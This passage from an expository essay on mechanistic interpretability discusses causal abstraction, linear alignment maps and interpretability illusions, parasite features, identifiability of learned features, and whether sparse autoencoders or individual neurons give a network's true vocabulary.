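Successful prediction may also support only part of an algorithm. The multiple-choice exam covers 57 subjects, and the candidate algorithm describes only how the model selects an option. It predicted errors fairly well, but it doesn't explain how the model works out any of the answers. In the price task, Huang and colleagues noticed that when a price failed the check against the lower bound, the model seemed to answer "no" without checking the upper bound. An algorithm that always makes both checks gives the same answers, so it could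 be a useful predictor without quite matching how the model works.

Someone also has to decide which new inputs count. Huang and colleagues define them as inputs changed in ways that should not affect how the model solves the task, and they chose changes that noticeably lowered its accuracy. A new currency sign counts as irrelevant because the candidate algorithm compares only the numbers. Someone who thought the model had learned a rule about dollar prices could say the new sign makes it a different task. The test therefore depends partly on the explanation it is meant to judge, although people can often agree on what a task is before they look inside the network.

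Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this kind of dependence. They say good explanations depend on the goals and background knowledge of the people using them, and that suitable limits on mappings may differ between tasks and between brains and machines. Their reply gives researchers a reason to discard many useless mappings, but it doesn't guarantee that only one algorithm will remain.

### Natural mappings and independent meanings

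Another option is to tighten the definition of implementation by allowing only "natural" mappings. Chalmers doubted that anyone could draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states, and thought that a theory of mind would need one. He suggested instead that a single, uniform mechanism should underlie each of an algorithm's steps. This would probably exclude the map in the four-input example, which someone had to fill in cell by cell. It may not exclude the XNOR translation, which is one short formula. Rejecting that translation would also require explaining why D₁ and D₂ are the circuit's real parts and B₂ is not.

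Other philosophers want to settle what a system's internal states represent before asking which algorithm it runs. On the more common view, a state gets its meaning from its causal role. B₂ means "the second pair match" because B₂ carries that information, the circuit uses the information, and B₂ can be wrong. But if any mapping is allowed, a system has as many sets of causal roles as it has algorithms, so causal roles can't settle which algorithm it runs. An independent account of meaning might settle this. For example, if the account required a single gate to carry the message "the second pair match", the one-step circuit would not count as running the two-stage algorithm. Such an account would need its own justification, because the circuit's responses to interventions don't supply one.

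In *How Computation Explains*, Richmond (2022) argues that scientists don't need a metaphysics of computation. On this view, computational explanations are useful because they help researchers build clear models of the causal structures they are looking for. Researchers could then reject the two-stage description of the one-step circuit simply because it misleads them about what will happen when a gate breaks or the circuit learns something new.

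## Do linear maps restore a unique answer?

Researchers usually respond to the matching theorem of Sutter and colleagues by allowing only linear alignment maps, in which every new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. This excludes many false matches but still allows more than one answer. Alice's and Bob's readings of the three-neuron XOR network both passed, and their variables were all weighted sums of neurons, apart from a constant in one of Bob's. Linear maps can also identify variables that a network doesn't seem to use.

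### What linearity rules out

The map in the four-input example worked because it could set the activations for each swap separately, which a linear map can't do. The network had h₁ = max(0, 2a + b), h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1) and output h₁ − 3h₂. The rival formula was v OR (NOT a AND b), where v is a AND NOT b.

Suppose we look for v in a single linear coordinate. On the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), h₂ is 0 and h₁ is 0, 1 and 2, so the coordinate takes three evenly spaced values. Copying its value from (0, 0) into a run on (1, 0) must then change the output twice as much as copying it into a run on (0, 1). Under the rival formula, this swap must turn a 1 into a 0 on (1, 0), so the output has to fall from 2 to 0.5 or less, a drop of at least 1.5. The output on (0, 1) then drops by at least 0.75, from 1 to 0.25 or less, which counts as a 0. But the formula still gives 1 there, because NOT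 a AND b is 1, so no linear map can satisfy both requirements.

### How networks store information

Whether this restriction is reasonable depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode features as directions or linear subspaces of their activations. One argument for the hypothesis is that each layer starts by computing weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so a layer can extract a feature stored along a direction in one step.

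The hypothesis requires features to be stored linearly, but not to line up with individual neurons. Some researchers expect them to line up this way, and a few do. Sutter and colleagues mention a 2015 finding that a single neuron in a language model could carry meaningful information. But many features don't line up with single neurons, so researchers began looking for directions that combine several. Linear methods for detecting, separating and erasing concepts have since worked well enough to support a large literature. This success shows that networks store a lot of information linearly, but not that they store all of it this way.

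There is also good evidence of exceptions. Sutter and colleagues cite research on recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly and on language models that use trigonometry to add. Whether some of these cases count as exceptions depends on how strictly we read the hypothesis. In the modular addition networks, numbers lay on circles, and no single direction identifies a position on a circle. On a clock face, for example, 1 o'clock and 5 o'clock are equally far to the right. Two coordinates do identify the position, so a circle is a counterexample if every feature must have its own direction, but not if a feature can occupy a plane.

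### A direction that works without being used

Even if a network stores its features linearly, a search for directions can find the wrong one. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that copies its input. For an input x, the three hidden neurons (h₁, h₂, h₃) have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

Only h₃ seems to contribute to the output. The neuron h₁ contains x but is disconnected, because its outgoing weight is 0. The neuron h₂ could affect the output but is dormant, because it is 0 on every input.

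The direction (1, 1, 0) combines the disconnected neuron with the dormant one, and the coordinate along it is proportional to h₁ + h₂. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, a swap along this direction must raise the sum from 1 to 5. The swap changes both neurons equally, so it adds 2 to each. The dormant neuron is now active, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

| Copied from the run on 5 into the run on 1 | Hidden values | Output |
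|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂, each with its own value | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The coordinate along (1, 1, 0) | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The same thing happens for any base x and source x′. The swap adds (x′ − x)/2 to both neurons, so the output is 2 × (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. A researcher who looked only at outputs would conclude that (1, 1, 0) carries the input just as h₃ does, even though copying both neurons in full doesn't change the output.

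### The same effect in language models

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, using indirect object identification, the naming task from the Pythia experiments. Earlier research had traced how the model passes on the position of the right name. Attention heads write this information to the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output, and later heads read it from there. The neurons in the MLP layer between these heads contribute very little.

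Distributed alignment search nevertheless found a direction in the MLP layer that seemed to carry the name's position. The layer has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the direction and repeated the swap. They also copied the whole layer. For comparison, they ran similar tests on a direction in the residual stream, removing the part that the three main name-reading heads could not detect.

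The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| Location | Direction found | Disconnected part removed | Everything at that location copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction behaves much like (1, 1, 0) in the small network, although its connected part is not completely dormant. The direction in the residual stream passes the same tests and is close to the direction to which the name-reading heads are most sensitive, which Makelov and colleagues calculated separately. So linear searches can succeed, but a successful swap is not enough to show that they have.

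They found a stronger version of the effect for factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. Swapping activations along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but this stopped working when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. This may explain why a popular method of editing facts can work even in layers that don't seem to store them, since the edit can activate a dormant pathway.

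### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label. One of their objections is that the test for illusions also classifies h₃ as an illusion, even though h₃ is the neuron that obviously carries the input.

Their calculation uses another disconnected direction in the small network besides (1, 0, 0). The output 2h₂ + h₃ stays the same if h₂ falls by 1 while h₃ rises by 2, so (0, −1, 2) is disconnected too. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along this shorter vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, an increase that is 20% of the original effect.

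The 40% figure depends on the length of the vector. If we stretch (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1 before the swap, the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0) keeps its full effect. Wu and colleagues expected stretching to make the apparent illusion larger, but here stretching removes it. Because the direction keeps some of its effect either way, neither version of the test gives a reason to prefer h₃ in this network. This supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the test in a different way. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP layer has many outputs instead of one.

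The small network also has a second description that fits equally well. Its output, 2h₂ + h₃, can be written as (h₁ + h₂) + (h₃ + h₂ − h₁). On every input, the first bracket is x and the second is 0, so in this description h₁ + h₂ carries the input and h₃ + h₂ − h₁ is dormant. As with Alice and Bob, the same sum is divided in two different ways. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" are artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles. They argue that such a rotation is less natural in a language model, where it would have to mix activations from separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

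Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from language models unconvincing. The swap in the MLP layer changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% in the residual stream. They reproduced this contrast, with about 4% and 70%, and concluded that the search had found nothing in the MLP layer. They object to the percentages in the table because a preference can halve without changing the answer, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already defended this measure in their original paper. They argued that models often combine several components, so three components that each removed half the preference would reliably change the answer.

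The objection to the factual recall experiment is more serious. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. According to Wu and colleagues, this amounts to testing an algorithm that just returns the source's answer, and many directions could match that algorithm. The name experiment doesn't have this weakness, because its test sentences used new names, objects and templates.

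Sutter and colleagues list this reply among the counterarguments to recent critiques of causal abstraction, along with *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) by Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald. Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a cause. If the causes are individual neurons, h₁ and h₂ are irrelevant, since the network still copies its input when both are deleted. But if directions can be causes, (1, 1, 0) matters, because setting the coordinate along it to zero when x is 1 gives the hidden values (0.5, −0.5, 1) and changes the output from 1 to 0.

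The choice of explanation also depends on its purpose. Either (1, 1, 0) or h₃ can be used to control the output, but someone who wants to know how the network normally produces its output has a reason to prefer h₃, because the swap along (1, 1, 0) depends on a neuron that is never active in normal use. Similarly, a successful edit to a fact is enough for an editor, but it is poor evidence of where the model stored the fact.

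### Parasite features

Wu and colleagues reasonably argue that disconnected directions are not suspicious in themselves. *Parasite Features*, the 2026 paper by Sutter and colleagues that gave the example of gender controlling "is" and "are", describes a related problem that can occur without disconnected directions. It defines a parasite feature as a combination of two causally independent directions. The discriminative direction, here gender, separates inputs, and the steering direction, here verb number, changes an output. Both may be active in normal use, and the model may use each for a different purpose.

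Suppose feminine subjects have values between 0.9 and 1.1 along the gender direction, and masculine subjects have values between −1.1 and −0.9. The model writes "is" when the value along the verb direction is below −2 and "are" when it is above 2, and every sentence starts at −3. A linear map can multiply any difference in gender value by 4 and add the result to the verb value. Swapping a feminine value into a masculine sentence then adds at least 4 × 1.8 = 7.2, which raises the verb value from −3 to at least 4.2 and changes the verb to "are". Swapping values between two masculine sentences changes the verb value by at most 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so it stays at or below −2.2 and the verb is still "is".

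Any multiplier between about 2.8 and 5 would work. The main theorem in *Parasite Features* generalises this calculation. Under the theorem, a suitable linear map exists if both directions exist, they are not parallel, and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. The proof, like the matching theorem, assumes that the network solves the task. A competent English model doesn't meet this condition for the gender rule, so the match can't be perfect, but a linear map can still get the swaps between groups right.

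Rotations are safer because they have to read and write along the same direction, so they can't multiply a small difference into a large one. But a second theorem shows that they can still produce parasites if the groups are already very far apart. In the example, each gender group would have to be more than 5 from the midpoint, instead of 0.9.

Sutter and colleagues compared rotations with a slightly more flexible map, which rotates the activations and then applies a linear map to just two of the new coordinates. The flexible map made gender control the verb more strongly than rotations did in Pythia-1B and Qwen2-1.5B. Its best score in Qwen2-1.5B was 2.83 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 2.03 for rotations. In GPT-2 Medium the two did about equally well, with best scores of 2.46 for the flexible map and 2.53 for rotations.

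A second experiment is more worrying because it concerns a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, whereas nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verb number in English. To add two-digit numbers, a model might record whether to carry a one. It would carry a one for 27 + 64 = 91 but not for 18 + 11 = 29, so copying the variable from the second sum into the first should change the first answer to 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of such sums right. Searches using rotations had found no carry variable in it, but a search using the flexible map seemed to find one.

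Three further tests suggest that this variable is a parasite:

- **Geometry:** Within the plane that the map had found, sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the model's answer changed along the other. For real agreement between subject and verb, the inputs and the matching outputs lay in the same regions.
- **Removal:** Deleting the plane reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random planes left it at 99.12% on average.
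- **Other amounts:** The same method could make the supposed carry variable change the answer by any whole number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number.

The last test is the most convincing, because changing a real carry variable should shift the answer by 10, and shouldn't work equally well for shifts of 3 or 7. The removal test is weaker, since models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. The results also don't rule out a carry variable that Llama encodes nonlinearly.

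Researchers who use linear maps therefore also face a trade-off. Rotations may be too limited to find some real variables, but maps flexible enough to find them also let in spurious ones. Parasites add to the number of algorithms that fit a network, but even if only one alignment passed the test, it could still be a parasite.

The definition also leaves room for disagreement, because Sutter and colleagues don't have a full account of when two directions are causally independent. They suggest that two directions are independent if they concern unrelated features of the training data and don't interact in the model's computation. In the gender example, we know from English grammar that the features are unrelated, but someone studying an unfamiliar task might not know which features are unrelated.

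### When learned blocks keep their meaning

Some kinds of ambiguity are harmless, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (October 2026) shows exactly which ones are always safe. It considers concepts that occupy a block of several coordinates. For example, two trained models might both store the time of day on a circle, with midnight at the top in one and on the right in the other. The individual coordinates differ, but each pair of coordinates still gives the time.

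Existing methods can recover such blocks under certain assumptions. One method requires the observed data to be a sum of contributions, one from each block. Even then, it cannot determine the blocks' order, and it recovers each block only up to an invertible transformation. The paper examines whether these ambiguities affect the result of intervening on a concept.

Linear maps don't restore a unique answer, provided that researchers update their record of which coordinates belong to which concept. The main theorem covers matches in which each high-level variable has its own block of coordinates and every intervention sets a whole block. Any invertible change within the blocks preserves all such matches, as does moving coordinates to new positions. Every other change breaks at least one match.

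Suppose two blocks contain one binary variable each, x₁ and x₂, and we mix them by defining y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂. No information is lost, because x₁ = y₁ XOR y₂. But setting x₁ to 0 now means setting y₁ equal to y₂, instead of fixing one block at a constant value. The translation between the one-step and two-stage XNOR circuits mixed variables in the same way, which is why simple changes to one circuit required rewiring the other.

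The theorem characterizes the changes of coordinates that preserve every concept that could be built on the blocks, but a change that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular concept. Suppose the concept is x₁ XOR x₂, and the change replaces x₁ with x₁ XOR x₃ and x₂ with x₂ XOR x₃. The two copies of x₃ cancel, so the concept has the same value as before.

The paper includes a small experiment with autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. The researchers trained one reference autoencoder and ten others on artificial data with two known concepts. Only four of the ten reconstructed the data well enough to keep. The researchers edited a concept in the reference model, translated the edit into each of these four models, and compared the results with the correct output. The normalised error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 when the models reconstructed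 their inputs without any edit. The result is encouraging, but the autoencoders' design matched the way the data were generated, and the researchers used labelled examples to find the concepts.

The theorem also assumes that the blocks are known, that each one belongs to a particular concept, and that the high-level algorithm matches the network exactly. It therefore can't be used to choose between h₃ and h₁ + h₂ in the copying network, or between Alice and Bob, because moving from one description to the other mixes the blocks. The paper leaves open how to find the right blocks.

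## Is there one correct set of features?

An alignment map connects a network to an algorithm whose variables someone has already named. Nobody has such an algorithm for most of what a language model does, so researchers often start by looking for features, the properties of the input that the model represents. If several lists of features describe the same activations equally well, two researchers can reach different explanations before either has traced a circuit.

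Statisticians faced this problem long before interpretability researchers did. For example, two microphones each record a different mixture of two voices, and the task is to recover the voices from the recordings alone. Independent component analysis tries to do this by looking for signals that are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other.

### Why independence is not enough

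The method fails if the sources are Gaussian, which means that their values follow a bell curve. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and rotate them by 45°:

- y₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2
- y₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2

Each new variable has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance, a measure of how much they vary together, is (Var x₂ − Var x₁)/2 = (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so y₁ and y₂ are independent Gaussians like the originals. Rotating by any other angle gives the same result, because the joint density is proportional to exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2), which depends only on distance from the origin, and rotations preserve that distance. Therefore, no amount of data can show which pair is the original.

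For non-Gaussian distributions, independence can rule out the rotated pair. If x₁ and x₂ are coin flips with values 1 and −1, then y₁ is 0 exactly when y₂ is √2 or −√2, so y₁ and y₂ are dependent. Comon proved in 1994 that if the mixing is linear and invertible and at most one source is Gaussian, independence determines the sources up to their order and scale.

That guarantee disappears when the mixing can be non-linear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, showed how to turn any set of continuous variables into independent ones, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. For height and weight, the first new variable is a person's height percentile, and the second is their weight percentile among people of the same height. Knowing the first doesn't help predict the second, and together they determine both height and weight. Starting with weight gives a different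 independent pair. Neither pair has to correspond to anything that causes people to be tall or heavy.

Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved a related result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Disentanglement means learning a representation in which each coordinate follows one underlying factor, such as an object's colour or position. Their theorem states that for any two or more independent factors z with a joint density, infinitely many one-to-one functions f leave the factors' distribution unchanged, even though every coordinate of f(z) changes with every coordinate of z almost everywhere. The proof converts the factors to Gaussians, rotates them and converts them back. For any model that generates images from z, there is therefore a second model that generates the same images from f(z), and no method that uses only the images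 can determine which is right.

They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The training settings and the random seed, which sets a model's initial weights, seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Since the theorem assumes nothing about the data beyond independence, it doesn't rule out methods that use extra information or restrict the mixing.

### What can make the answer unique

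Extra information about context is sometimes enough to identify one set of features. Suppose the variance of x₂ is 4 in a second context, while that of x₁ is still 1. The covariance of y₁ and y₂ is then (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent. Apart from changes of order and scale, only the original pair is independent in both contexts. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) extended this idea to non-linear mixing. Their result requires an observed auxiliary variable, such as time or a class label, and the distributions of the sources have to vary enough with it.

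Interventions can also help. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires and colleagues, 2023) studies hidden variables that influence one another linearly and that the experimenter sees only as a linear mixture. One intervention on each hidden variable is enough to identify them. If even one variable lacks an intervention, different models can fit all the data.

This result helps interpretability researchers less than it might seem to, because it assumes that each intervention acts on one hidden variable. Researchers can intervene on a network as often as they like, but they first have to choose a direction in which to change its activations. They don't yet know whether that direction corresponds to one variable, and that is what they are trying to find out.

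### Sparse dictionaries

Most interpretability researchers have instead relied on sparsity, the assumption that a network has many features but uses only a few at a time. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that sparsity can be enough to determine the features uniquely, even if they are not independent.

In this setting, each data point is y = Aa. The matrix A is the dictionary, whose m columns are directions in an n-dimensional space. The code a lists how strongly each direction is active, and at most k of its entries are non-zero. The main assumption, called the spark condition, is that no two such codes give the same data point. Equivalently, any 2k columns of A are linearly independent, so 2k can't exceed n.

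Let C(m, k) be the number of ways to choose k entries from m. By the theorem, there is a set of k × C(m, k)² codes that is enough to identify any A that meets the spark condition. Any dictionary of m entries that reproduces the resulting data with at most k active entries then matches A except for the order and non-zero scaling of its entries. If researchers draw the codes at random, k + 1 codes for each possible combination of active entries are enough with probability one.

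For k = 1, a geometric example comes close to a proof. If a dictionary in the plane has the entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and only one entry is active at a time, the data lie on three lines through the origin. Any other three-entry dictionary for the same data needs one entry along each line, so it can differ only in the order and length of its entries.

However, the answer is unique only for a given k. For example, the data might consist of a network's activations for four pictures, a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square, where each activation is the sum of one direction for colour and one for shape. A dictionary with the entries "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" reproduces all four activations with two active entries each. A dictionary with one entry per picture also reproduces them, with one active entry each. Only the second dictionary is allowed if k is 1,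 but both are allowed if k is 2. The theorem doesn't determine which is correct in that case, because the data lack some of the combinations it requires, such as "red" with "blue".

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a more extreme case. If two features always occur together, no method based only on reconstructing the activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

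### Different seeds, different features

Researchers usually look for such a dictionary in a language model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that expresses the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder selects which entries are active, and its decoder adds up their directions. Olah and others hoped that SAEs could eventually list every feature in a model, which would let researchers check for properties such as never lying.

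Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether there is a single list of features to find. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 entries, on a layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random seed. They then paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other to maximize the average similarity, so the order of entries didn't matter. They counted a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder directions led to the same pairing and each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

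Only 42% of the features were shared between sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different random seeds. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 entries, 30% were shared. Training more SAEs reduced the proportion of unmatched features slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the features in an average SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when the feature was active. The closest available partner in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second SAE could have missed the country-name feature, so a good description is not evidence that another run would find the same feature.

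These results don't contradict the uniqueness theorem, because SAEs don't meet its conditions. SAEs leave some reconstruction error, and Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima in which training can stop. The theorem also requires impossibly many data points. Even the version with random codes requires more than 10¹¹⁰ for a dictionary of 32,768 entries with 32 active at a time. Uniqueness might hold with far fewer, but Hillar and Sommer's theorem doesn't guarantee it.

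Stability also depends on the SAE's design. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest entries. An older design that penalises the total activation was more stable, and earlier studies had found that over 90% of features matched in smaller SAEs of this kind on GPT-2. Longer training raised the overlap, but larger dictionaries lowered it, which weakens the hope that a large enough dictionary will contain every feature.

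Song and colleagues (2025) responded in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* by calling on researchers to measure agreement between runs routinely. Their score pairs the features of two dictionaries and averages the similarity of the pairs. With suitable design choices, TopK SAEs reached 0.80 on language-model activations. This score is not directly comparable to the 30% figure, which counts only features that pass a stricter test. If 60% of pairs were identical and the other 40% had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% of the features would pass that test.

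*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features strictly matched. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. Two SAEs can thus perform nearly equally well with very few features in common, much as two networks can compute the same function in different ways. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that an SAE trained on less data will eventually match one trained on the full data, but the proof assumes that all the best solutions share the same features.

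The disagreement may be less serious than these percentages suggest. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and cluster in small subspaces that do recur across seeds. If so, different runs recover the same subspaces but use different axes to describe them. For a circular feature, like the numbers in modular addition, there may be no right choice of axes. It would still be a mistake to report one run's axes as the model's own concepts.

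### Are the features basic units?

Even if every training run produced the same dictionary of features, some of those features might break down into smaller ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAE features are canonical, which they define as unique, complete and atomic.

To test completeness, the researchers added entries from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some improved its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. Others could replace entries already in the smaller SAE. To test whether features are atomic, the researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries, compared with 49,152 in the original, and explained about 55% of the variation in the original's directions, using about four entries for each. It broke a feature for Einstein down into parts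 that included "scientist" and "Germany".

This is the same ambiguity as in the four pictures. Whether "Einstein" or "scientist" is the better entry depends on whether someone wants fewer active entries or a smaller dictionary. The parts found so far leave 45% of the variation unexplained, so the experiment doesn't show that the smaller dictionary is the real one either. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task.

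### Does the network already supply a vocabulary?

A network's own neurons don't depend on an SAE's random seed, but researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation for this was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly.

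In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped popularise the original evidence for superposition and now thinks that he and others misread it.

One famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), Cammarata found that it detects sharp, outward-spreading V shapes. Fox faces, flames and jets of water also activate it, while round shapes suppress it. Another well-known example seemed to show a car feature hidden among dog neurons. In the new account, reported in 高's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), those neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera.

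Cammarata also retrained image models with newer design elements but the same size and training data. In the last layer, 99–100% of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Another experiment shrank one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the model. The neurons then represented broader categories, such as curves and closed loops in general rather than curves at particular angles. They should have represented arbitrary mixtures if networks combine unrelated features when they have too few neurons.

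For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, in which Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations, or poles, separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many apparently odd combinations made sense given how the neuron had developed. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

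AI agents tested the descriptions of 200 randomly chosen neurons by writing new texts. For the descriptions they could evaluate, 76% of the texts meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of similar texts that were not supposed to. These results are better evidence for the descriptions than a fit to old examples, although a neuron may still have other uses that nobody tested.

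In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give more systematic evidence from one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many small sub-networks, called experts. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts on each pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given a neuron's description, a judge model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

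### Objections to the essay

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, and advises against treating it as precise. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so whether it has one job depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

Other critics question how far the results extend. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 models and measured how many neurons each needs per token to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger total number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons were clear, a person could hardly follow an explanation of a single prediction that mentions 286,000 of them.

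testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the Goodfire results came from. Descriptions that work on ordinary documents may fail on gibberish, jailbreaks or patterns that a model has to learn from its prompt, and these are often the cases where people most want an explanation.

Neurons are also only part of a transformer. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) agrees with the essay about the neurons but expects something like superposition in the residual stream. If this second claim is right, researchers may still need a learned dictionary to describe what one layer passes to the next.

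### Neurons inside learned dictionaries

Learned dictionaries rediscover neurons to some extent, as one might expect if neurons are a good vocabulary. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. They call a dictionary entry a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of the same neuron. In later layers, neuron features often accounted for about half of all activity.

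The researchers also compared transcoders trained with different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The last two columns of this table give the share of each kind of entry that had a strong match in another seed, calculated from their counts:

| Dictionary size | Neuron features | Neuron features that recurred | Other entries that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 8,100 | 94% | About 9% |
| 256,000 | 14,200 | 89% | About 3% |
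| 1 million | 11,500 | 91% | About 1% |

So the part of the dictionary that doesn't depend on the seed consists largely of copies of neurons. But in Shabalin and Piotrowski's largest dictionary, about 11,500 other entries also recurred, slightly more than the number of recurring neuron features. Their counts therefore don't quite support their claim that only neuron features recur. These other entries are a tiny share of the million in the dictionary, but they are stable features that no single neuron explains.

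After a small learned correction, the strongest neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but transcoders were much better at representing specific two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature for a phrase was most active on that phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons.

### Is a legible vocabulary the only one?

There is a stronger case for treating neurons as a network's own units than for treating SAE entries that way. The network applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons of a layer generally changes what the network computes. In a ReLU network, only reordering and rescaling the neurons always preserve the computation. The residual stream has no such natural axes, because it only adds up what the layers write to it.

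This makes the list of neurons unique for a given network, but it was already unique when researchers thought that neurons were unreadable. The essay adds evidence that the neurons have short descriptions, and a neuron can have more than one. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the word "John" more likely in two unrelated prompts. One is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention "John". The neuron has one simple effect on the output, even though its inputs mix software with scripture. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

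We can't use legibility to choose between neurons and dictionaries either, since both can be legible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even in a network without superposition. A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that superposition is present, because, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, features can be perpendicular to one another without lining up with neurons. If the variables y₁ and y₂ from the Gaussian example were neurons, each would respond to both x₁ and x₂, even though there are only two features and two neurons. Rotating them back would give a cleaner description, with one variable for each feature.

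Two people who agree on what every neuron represents could still disagree about which algorithm the network implements. Alice and Bob, for example, agreed on what each neuron in their XOR network represented but drew different circuits.

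## Do real language models have several valid circuits?

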